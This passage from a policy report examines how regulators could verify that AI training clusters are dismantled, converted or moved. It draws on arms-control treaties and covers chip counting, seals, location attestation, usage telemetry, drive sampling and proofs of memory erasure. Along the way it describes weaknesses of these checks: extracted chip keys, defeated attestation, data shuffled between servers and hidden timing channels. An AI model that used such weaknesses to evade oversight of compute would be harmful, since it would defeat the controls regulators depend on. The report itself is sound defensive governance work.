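The last part of this definition has no close nuclear equivalent. A reactor vessel is heavy, radioactive and of little use elsewhere, so removing it takes away most of a site's capability. But a cluster's accelerators can be running in another building within days. An inspector could truthfully report that a hall is empty while its former accelerators train a model in the next town, so the inspection record has to track the chips.

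### Deciding how reversible a change can be

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a converted plant must be no easier to return to weapons production than an ordinary plant. This works because a nerve-agent plant has equipment that an ordinary factory does not need, and inspectors can watch workers destroy it. A training cluster that has moved to inference often has no such equipment, since ordinary inference sites use the same accelerators. Its closest equivalent is the fast network between servers. An operator could remove that network if the new work needed only small groups of chips, but serving a single large model may still require fast links. So a converted cluster might be no easier to return to training than other inference sites and still be able to return within a day.

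The Convention has another test for plants that states temporarily converted to destroy chemical weapons. Restarting weapons production at such a plant must take at least as long as it would at a closed plant under maintenance, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. A regulator could similarly ask how long a converted cluster would take to resume training. Suppose the operator of 100,000 H100s removed the fast network and could reinstall it in 10 days. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take the cluster about 23 more days, for a total of 33. The Convention allows up to four routine inspections a year at a closed production plant, or about one every 91 days if evenly spaced. At that rate, the operator could reconnect the cluster, finish the run and remove the network again between two visits. The regulator would need either a conversion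 that takes longer to undo or more frequent checks.

Russia and the United States might also have argued less if they had agreed on a method for each type of launcher before work began. One of Podvig's readers pointed out that the launch tubes for one Russian missile have no gas generators, so a general instruction to remove the generators would not have applied to those tubes. Chips vary too, so a regulator would need to specify which part of each chip model an operator must destroy, and update the list when a new model arrives.

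Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, if the Council and the state cannot agree on how to verify a conversion, inspectors stay on site and monitor the work continuously with instruments. A chip regulator could apply the same rule when an operator proposes an unfamiliar method. The work could go ahead, but the operator would have to host inspectors until the regulator accepted the method, which would give the operator a reason to choose one that is easy to check.

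Inspectors' continued access can make up for a conversion that is easy to undo, but only while the law or treaty granting it remains in force. The United States, for example, recently abolished a programme under which foreign data centres had agreed to inspections. A regulator should therefore require physical destruction where a restart would still be dangerous after its powers lapse, and rely on inspections elsewhere. Destruction probably suits only a few cases, such as broken accelerators that could be repaired.

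### Why chips and weights are harder

Arms inspectors have dealt with fairly small numbers of large objects. There were 97 chemical plants, and a country that converted a bomber could show the other side the whole aircraft. One AI cluster can contain more than 100,000 accelerators, each small enough to carry in a bag. At one minute per chip, checking 100,000 serial numbers would take one inspector 1,667 hours, or about 208 eight-hour days. That is about 6% of the working time OPCW inspectors spent on all their inspections and missions in 2024. Better tools could cut the time considerably, but a treaty-style inspection of every item would still be a large job at each site.

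Satellites can help find silos and bombers, so treaty partners can partly check each other's declarations. Satellites may also reveal a large data centre, but they cannot show that someone has taken 500 chips out of it.

Chips also have a large lawful market. Nobody can legally buy a Trident launch tube, whereas retired accelerators may be worth thousands of dollars each. This affects how long a procedure can take. If a state waited for its facility agreement before filing its detailed plan, a contested chemical conversion could involve:

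90 + 90 + 90 + 180 = 450 days

This leaves out the time needed to write the inspection report and convene the Conference. At the 30% annual loss in value assumed earlier, 18,000 chips worth $180 million would lose about 36% of their value, or $64 million, in 450 days. A government can tolerate such a procedure for one of its factories, but a private owner would have a strong reason not to apply.

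Long inspections may still be necessary even though chips age quickly. At the same rate, a $10,000 chip would be worth about $280 after ten years, the length of the Convention's access period, and few companies would still want it. But a working H100 can do as many calculations a second when it is ten years old as when it was new, and better training methods may let it accomplish more. The Convention covers plants that states used decades before it came into force, so age alone does not exempt them. A chip regulator could still stop tracking old chip models one by one, after checking what a large group of them could do with current methods.

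The comparison with arms treaties fits model weights worst, because deleting a model file removes only one copy of it. Destroying a tonne of chemical agent reduces the world's stock by a tonne, and member states have destroyed 72,304 tonnes of declared agents, according to NACWC.

Chemical weapons can also leave evidence after a state has removed them. Inspectors at a converted plant can test samples for banned chemicals and their stable by-products and breakdown products. A properly purged drive has no comparable residue for inspectors to test.

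Inspectors can verify destruction without publicly identifying the owner. One of the eight states that declared chemical weapons asked the OPCW to protect its identity, and the OPCW still calls it only "a State Party" in its public report. Inspectors nevertheless verified the destruction of its declared weapons. A chip regulator could publish totals for destroyed and transferred chips without naming their owners, although inspectors would still need the full inventory.

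## How could inspectors check that a cluster was dismantled, converted or moved as planned?

Suppose the regulator has approved the upgrade in the earlier example. An operator with 100,000 H100s will remove 20,000 of them, sending 12,000 to a university, 6,000 to a dealer and 2,000 to a shredder. Inspectors then have to confirm that each chip reached its planned destination and that no unpublished weights left the building in the process.

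Inspectors could already do much of the work of checking that a cluster was dismantled. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, conclude that governments could start physical inspections immediately, while most of the technical methods they reviewed need years of research. Inspectors would find it harder to check model weights than chips, and harder still to check what an operator does with chips that stay in their racks.

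### Tools for watching hardware

| Tool | What it shows | What it cannot show | How ready it is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cameras | Who handled a rack or crate, and when | Which chips are inside a closed server | In use at nuclear sites |
| Seals | Whether someone has opened a crate since an inspector closed it | What went into the crate | In use at nuclear sites; not enough alone against a state |
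| Exit monitoring | Hardware leaving through a watched door | Data leaving over a cable | Ordinary security equipment, but it needs staff day and night |
| Power and heat readings | Roughly how much hardware is running | Where idle chips are | Meters exist; working out what the chips are doing is much harder |
| Satellite images | Large buildings, substations and waste heat | How many chips are inside | Usable now for large sites |
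| Chip-location checks | Roughly where a working chip is | Where a switched-off chip is | Weak versions possible in months, secure ones probably in years |

Cameras and seals have the longest track record. The International Atomic Energy Agency has over 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities, according to figures that Scher and colleagues quote.

How much inspectors can trust a seal depends on who might want to break it. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya treats seals as one layer of defence and calls for continuous monitoring of who enters a data centre and which devices they touch. The paper assumes the worst case, in which a government and all its companies work together to deceive foreign inspectors. A national regulator checking one company has an easier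 task, because it can call on the police and the company's staff can report wrongdoing to it. Domestic regulators may therefore be able to rely on tools that are too weak for verifying a treaty.

### Counting, packing and leaving

Before anyone unplugs a server, the operator signs a list of chip serial numbers, and inspectors compare it with the manufacturer's sales records and the machines in the racks. They need the sales records because the operator could have left chips off the list.

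Reading all 20,000 serial numbers at one a minute would take 333 hours. Reading a random sample of 300 would take five hours, and if 1% of the listed chips were missing, the sample would include at least one missing chip about 95% of the time. The inspectors must choose the sample themselves, after the operator has signed the list.

A label can end up on the wrong chip, so an electronic check is useful too. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which draws on a RAND report, each H100 has keys fused into it at manufacture and can use them to identify itself remotely. The conference talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* describes this kind of attestation as an existing technology for showing an outsider that a chip is a real Nvidia product. But *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji et al., 2026) reports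 that researchers have defeated the H100's confidential-computing mode, which includes this attestation, with low-cost attacks. The 2,000 broken chips may be unable to respond, so inspectors have to rely on labels and sales records for those.

Technicians then remove the servers in batches. For each crate, someone scans the contents, an inspector watches the packing and applies a numbered seal, and the log records the time, the seal number and the people present. An inspector who arrives after the crate is closed can confirm only that the seal is intact.

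Guards at the exit compare each crate with the log. A 1987 missile treaty let inspectors at a former missile plant weigh departing vehicles that were large enough to hold a missile, and X-ray some of them. That size limit would not work for a cluster, because an accelerator fits in a bag and a drive fits in a pocket. Guards would have to screen people as well as lorries for as long as the work lasted.

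### Transport, arrival and location checks

Each carrier signs for the sealed crates and gets a signature when handing them over. At the university, an inspector checks the seals, scans the 1,500 servers and compares the numbers with the departure log. Once the servers are running, the inspector can also verify the chips' identities electronically. An inspector does the same check when the dealer's 6,000 chips arrive, but this shows only that the dealer received them. The dealer then has to keep the same records for each buyer.

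Location checks could track chips after delivery, and bills before the US Congress would require such checks for exported chips. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with its private key, and the server measures the delay. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a round trip of four milliseconds means the chip is at most 400 kilometres away. A slow connection can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but never closer. The regulator can narrow down the chip's location by using several servers.

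This check would show whether a chip meant for Texas was in Asia, but not whether someone had moved it from a declared hall to the warehouse next door. Scher and Thiergart identify the private key as the main weakness, because anyone who extracted it could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Researchers are also studying whether measurable quirks of an individual chip could help verify its location, as in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026).

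Scher and colleagues expect chip tracking that is secure against a capable state to take two to five years to develop, although less secure versions might be ready in months. They base this on a 2024 estimate and knew of no significant progress since. Owners could also refuse a firmware update that added tracking to existing chips.

### Destruction and the final count

Inspectors should scan each chip's serial number before the chip goes into the shredder, because they can't read it from the fragments. Scanning 2,000 chips takes about 33 hours. Inspectors can point a camera at the shredder's intake to check that the chips they scanned are the ones that go in.

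The final reconciliation is simple arithmetic. Suppose the university has receipts for 11,992 chips, the dealer for 6,000, and the destruction log lists 2,000:

20,000 − (11,992 + 6,000 + 2,000) = 8

The eight missing chips probably belong to one server. It may still be in its rack, it may have reached the university with an unreadable label, or someone may have stolen it. The departure log narrows the search by showing whether the server left the hall.

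The regulator and the operator should agree in advance on how to investigate such gaps. Cankaya warns that an agreement will collapse if inspectors treat every technical error as deliberate cheating, and that it will do little to deter cheats if they can pass off every discrepancy as a malfunction. The remedy in the working paper is a series of increasingly intrusive checks that ends with a finding of either error or malice. For the eight chips, that might mean searching the hall, then reviewing the camera footage, then interviewing the staff who packed that batch.

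### Why a fall in power use proves little

An H100 uses up to 700 watts, so the dealer's 6,000 chips draw about 4.2 megawatts at full load. When the operator disconnects them, the site's power use falls by about that much, whether the chips go to the dealer, an undeclared buyer or a locked room on site. It falls by almost as much if the chips are switched off but left in their racks. The operator is also installing faster chips, so the site's total power use may rise while thousands of old chips leave.

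Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a thermal image mostly repeats what the power meter shows. Small removals are difficult to detect with either method. Switching off 500 H100s cuts power use by 350 kilowatts, or 0.5% of the 70 megawatts that the original 100,000 chips would draw, and ordinary changes in workload could hide that drop.

Power readings are better evidence that chips are not running. If inspectors cannot verify what a cluster is doing, the draft treaty requires the operator to switch it off and inspectors to check that it stays off, which they could do with a power meter. A meter could also reveal a problem after a sale. If the buyer's warehouse suddenly draws four megawatts, the chips stored there are probably running.

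### Telling training from inference

If an operator converts a cluster of 100,000 H100s from training to inference, the serial numbers stay the same, so inspectors have to look at what the chips do.

During training, chips constantly exchange large updates to the model, while a model that answers questions in text sends users comparatively little data. A cloud company's usage data can probably reveal a large training run, but Heim and colleagues list doing this reliably when customers try to hide their work as an unsolved problem. Scher and Thiergart also doubt that power use and similar readings would expose a cheating state. They think the readings might be enough if inspectors had temporary access to the code, which would give them correctly labelled examples of each kind of work for comparison.

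Limiting the network looks more promising. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. A trillion-weight model would easily fit in one group. An outside link of 100 megabits a second could carry about three million tokens (the word fragments that language models produce) a second at four bytes each, but would take 44 hours to exchange two terabytes of training updates. At 10 terabits a second, that exchange would take 1.6 seconds.

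The limit would not stop training inside a group. At the speed assumed in the draft treaty, 128 H100s would reach the treaty's cap of 10²⁴ operations in about 91 days, but a run of 10²⁶ operations would take them 25 years. A regulator worried only about the largest models might accept that. Inspectors would still need to confirm that no other cables joined the groups. Services that generate video would also need faster links.

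#### Testing and rerunning the work

Monfared and colleagues tested another way to check whether a chip is in use, without relying on its own usage counters, which an owner with full control of the machine can reset or forge. An outside computer sends the chip a demanding task at an unpredictable time and measures how long the answer takes. If the answer is late, the chip may have been busy with something else. They tried puzzles that occupy many parts of the chip at once, calculations whose steps must be done in order, large matrix multiplications, and a test of whether data is really in the chip's own memory.

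The researchers found useful patterns, but they describe the measurements as indicators, not proof. The tests are probably better at telling a busy chip from an idle one than at telling training from inference, because training and inference both consist mostly of matrix multiplication.

Inspectors could also rerun some of the work. The operator would declare what its chips computed, and inspectors would repeat a random sample of those computations. Small rounding differences have been an obstacle, because an operator could blame them for any mismatch. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that modern inference software gives exactly repeatable results if the verifier knows certain details of how it ran. For training, an operator could save snapshots of the weights so that inspectors could replay the steps between them, but *Hardware-Level Governance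 of AI Compute* rates such methods as needing further research.

Because rerunning declared work does not reveal undeclared work, inspectors have to add up the chip-hours they can account for and check whether the rest would be enough for a forbidden run. Over 90 days, 100,000 chips provide 216 million chip-hours. At half the H100's 16-bit speed, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 56 million chip-hours, or 26% of the total, so inspectors could rule it out by accounting for more than 74% of the hours. To rule out a run of 10²⁴ operations, they would have to account for more than 99.7%. Records that rule out the larger run may therefore be almost no evidence against the smaller one.

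#### Why one visit is not enough

A single check on the day of conversion shows only that the cluster was doing inference that day. The operator knows the date and can resume training afterwards, possibly just by changing the software.

Unannounced visits are better, but one a year would still miss most violations. A 10²⁶ FLOP training run lasts about 23 days, so a visit on a random day of the year has a 6% chance of coinciding with it. Twelve such visits a year would raise the chance to about 54%. A conversion that leaves the chips and fast links in place therefore needs continuous monitoring, or at least records that inspectors can check later.

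### One uncleaned drive among 10,000

Suppose the operator also removes 10,000 storage drives from the building during the upgrade and says it has purged them all. Inspectors choose 300 at random and try to read them.

If 100 drives still contain data, each has a 3% chance of being in the sample and a 97% chance of escaping it. The chance of finding at least one is about:

1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

If only one of 10,000 drives still contains data, inspectors who check 300 at random have a 3% chance of finding it. To have a 95% chance, they would have to check 9,500.

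Sampling drives is a good way to catch a contractor who has stopped wiping them, as happened at Morgan Stanley, but it is unlikely to catch someone who deliberately keeps a single drive, which can hold an entire trillion-weight model. A missing chip matters less, because one H100 out of 20,000 adds very little to anyone's ability to train a model.

A heavy penalty would make up for only some of this. Cankaya cites the principle that cheating is not worthwhile if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the expected gain. With a 3% chance of detection, the penalty would have to be more than 33 times the gain, or over $3.3 billion if a stolen model were worth $100 million to the person keeping the drive. Random checks are much less effective against someone who needs to remove a drive only once than against someone who has to cheat repeatedly and could be caught each time.

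A regulator should require a record for every drive that has held unpublished weights and inspect a sample of the drives to test whether the records are accurate. Alternatively, automated equipment could check every drive, or the operator could destroy all of them.

The calculation also assumes that inspectors recognise every uncleaned drive they examine. If they recognised only 80% of them, the chance of finding at least one of the 100 would fall to about 91%.

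### Proofs of secure erasure

When a cluster changes tenants, most of the storage stays in the building and under the operator's control. A proof of secure erasure could test all of it at once. The inspector's computer sends enough random data to fill the device's entire memory, then requests the contents of randomly chosen locations, which the device must return correctly and quickly. If the operator has kept old data there, some of the new data will not fit, and some of the responses will be wrong or late.

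Sending that much random data can be slow. In the method of Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, the inspector can send a short random seed instead, and the device uses it to calculate the data. Each stored value, or label, depends on earlier ones:

L(n) = H(n, L(p₁), …, L(pₖ))

Here H is a hash function, which turns any input into a short, unpredictable number, and p₁ to pₖ are the earlier positions that feed into position n. An operator could try to discard some labels and recalculate them when asked. To prevent this, the method keeps only labels that would take a long chain of calculations to rebuild, and the inspector rejects any answer that takes longer than a set limit.

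In *Memory Wipes*, the engineering blogger samdorey calculated this limit for a server with H200 chips. The server's ordinary processors could compute 40.9 million hashes a second, or 40,900 in the one millisecond allowed for an answer. Rebuilding a missing label would take at least 65,536 hashes, so a device that had not stored the label would answer too late.

Inspectors can request stored data many times because each request takes little time, unlike checking a drive by hand. If old data takes up a fraction *f* of the memory, the chance that it goes undetected after *r* random requests is roughly (1 − *f*)ʳ. A one-terabyte model would fill only 0.2% of a rack with 500 terabytes of memory and storage, but 1,500 requests would detect it about 95% of the time. At one millisecond each, the requests would take 1.5 seconds.

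#### What the proof assumes

The device must not be able to get outside help in time to answer. Older methods required inspectors to cut it off from every network. Bursuc and colleagues showed that this is unnecessary if any outside helper is so far away that its replies would arrive too late. In a data centre, however, the nearest possible helper is the next server, so inspectors must test all connected machines together. Otherwise, the operator could move old data between them during the test. Inspectors also need to know how much memory each machine really has, because old data could remain in any memory they don't know about.

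The test can never cover all of a device's memory, because the device needs a basic operating system and drivers to run it. samdorey expects to reduce the untested memory to less than one gigabyte per device. That is too small to hold a trillion-weight model, but one gigabyte in each of 12,500 servers adds up to 12.5 terabytes. Purging is also meant to stop a specialist laboratory from recovering data, and the proof does not do this. Bursuc and colleagues designed the method to remove malicious software from cheap devices, not to destroy secrets.

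#### From tiny devices to clusters

Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, ran seven memory-erasure methods on three small controllers, the largest with 440 kilobytes of memory. All were feasible, though slow devices took several seconds, and no method was best in every setting. One older method can provably erase only 1/32 of a device's memory. In the paper's example for a newer method, 71 timed questions guarantee that 90% of an eight-kilobyte memory is erased, with a one-in-1,000 chance of error.

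AI servers have millions of times more memory. On a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, samdorey erased over 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes of working memory and all of an attached drive. In the H200 tests, filling 130 gigabytes meant calculating about 2,000 times as many labels as the memory could hold, because the device has to discard most of them. This would have taken 61 hours as a single task. Dividing the memory into smaller parts made it much faster, and samdorey estimates that erasing one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system, excluding its drives, would take 43 minutes.

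Filling the drives is the slowest step. A one-terabyte drive advertised at 4,000 megabytes a second slowed to an average of about 160 and took an hour and 35 minutes to fill. A GB200 system with 15 terabytes of storage could take more than 24 hours unless its drives can be filled in parallel. These are projections from small tests, and samdorey has corrected the original figures, which left out part of the security requirement.

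A proof of erasure for a large cluster might take only about a day if all the servers ran it at the same time, but the operator would have to stop all other work. At the Colossus lease's full rate of $1.25 billion a month, a day offline would cost about $41 million. Network switches have memory too, and samdorey has yet to work out how to wipe it. For now, an operator changing tenants would do better to purge or replace the drives and restart the servers. Proofs of erasure may become useful for checking the working memory of machines that stay in service.

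### Confidentiality and access

Checking what chips do exposes far more of a company's confidential information than checking where they are. Inspectors who reran a company's work would need its model and some of its customers' requests.

To limit this, Cankaya proposes that devices on the network cables record a hash of the data passing through, which identifies the data without revealing its contents. The operator keeps the data. Inspectors later select some of the hashes at random, and the operator must enter the matching data into an isolated computer at the site. That computer outputs only what both sides agreed to disclose, such as whether the work was inference on a permitted model.

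Hashes of the data would not reveal a message hidden in the timing of the signals. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) describes a gateway meant to remove such hidden channels, so that an operator could not secretly send out the results of undeclared work through the monitored cables. The gateway, which was still a design in April 2026, would not require a processor that both sides trust. Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

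Inspectors checking a retirement plan need to see the packing area, the exits, the shredder and the departing drives, but not the machines running other customers' work. The draft treaty would allow more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive sites, such as military data centres. It also suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any covered cluster from an international airport within 12 hours. Inspectors need the same access rights at a dealer's warehouse as at the data centre, or they won't be able to check hardware after it leaves.

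### Chips that nobody declared

Even a perfect final count can miss chips that were never on the list. The table below gives the draft treaty authors' estimates of how hard it would be to find undeclared sites. The power figures assume 700 watts per chip and exclude cooling.

| Chips at the site (H100-equivalents) | Power for the chips | How hard the site is to find | Value of satellite and aerial images | When the draft's timetable expects registration |
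| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 70 MW | Easy | Very useful | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 7 MW | Probably fairly easy | Very useful | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.7 MW | Unclear | Somewhat useful | Day 10 |
| 16 to 100 | Up to 0.07 MW | Possibly quite difficult | None | Within two years |

These are judgements rather than measurements, and the timetable assumes that governments make a determined effort under a treaty. Scher and colleagues point out that the largest sites need transmission lines and substations that satellites can see. Because some factories use as much electricity, Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to places such as aluminium smelters to confirm that they are still smelters.

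A retired batch is likely to fall in the lower half of the table. The dealer's 6,000 chips would use 4.2 megawatts at a single site, but much less per site if the dealer split them up. At that size, investigators depend more on sales records, interviews with technicians, whistleblowers and monitoring of illegal trade. Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because scattered sites may be able to train a model together.

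Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and one million H100s into China, a wide range that reflects how little is known about these chips. Their draft would let states demand challenge inspections of suspected sites, up to 20 a year in each country. That might be enough to investigate a few large buildings, but not thousands of small rooms. If investigators later found a few H100s in one of those rooms, they could at least use the serial numbers from a retirement plan to trace the last registered owner.
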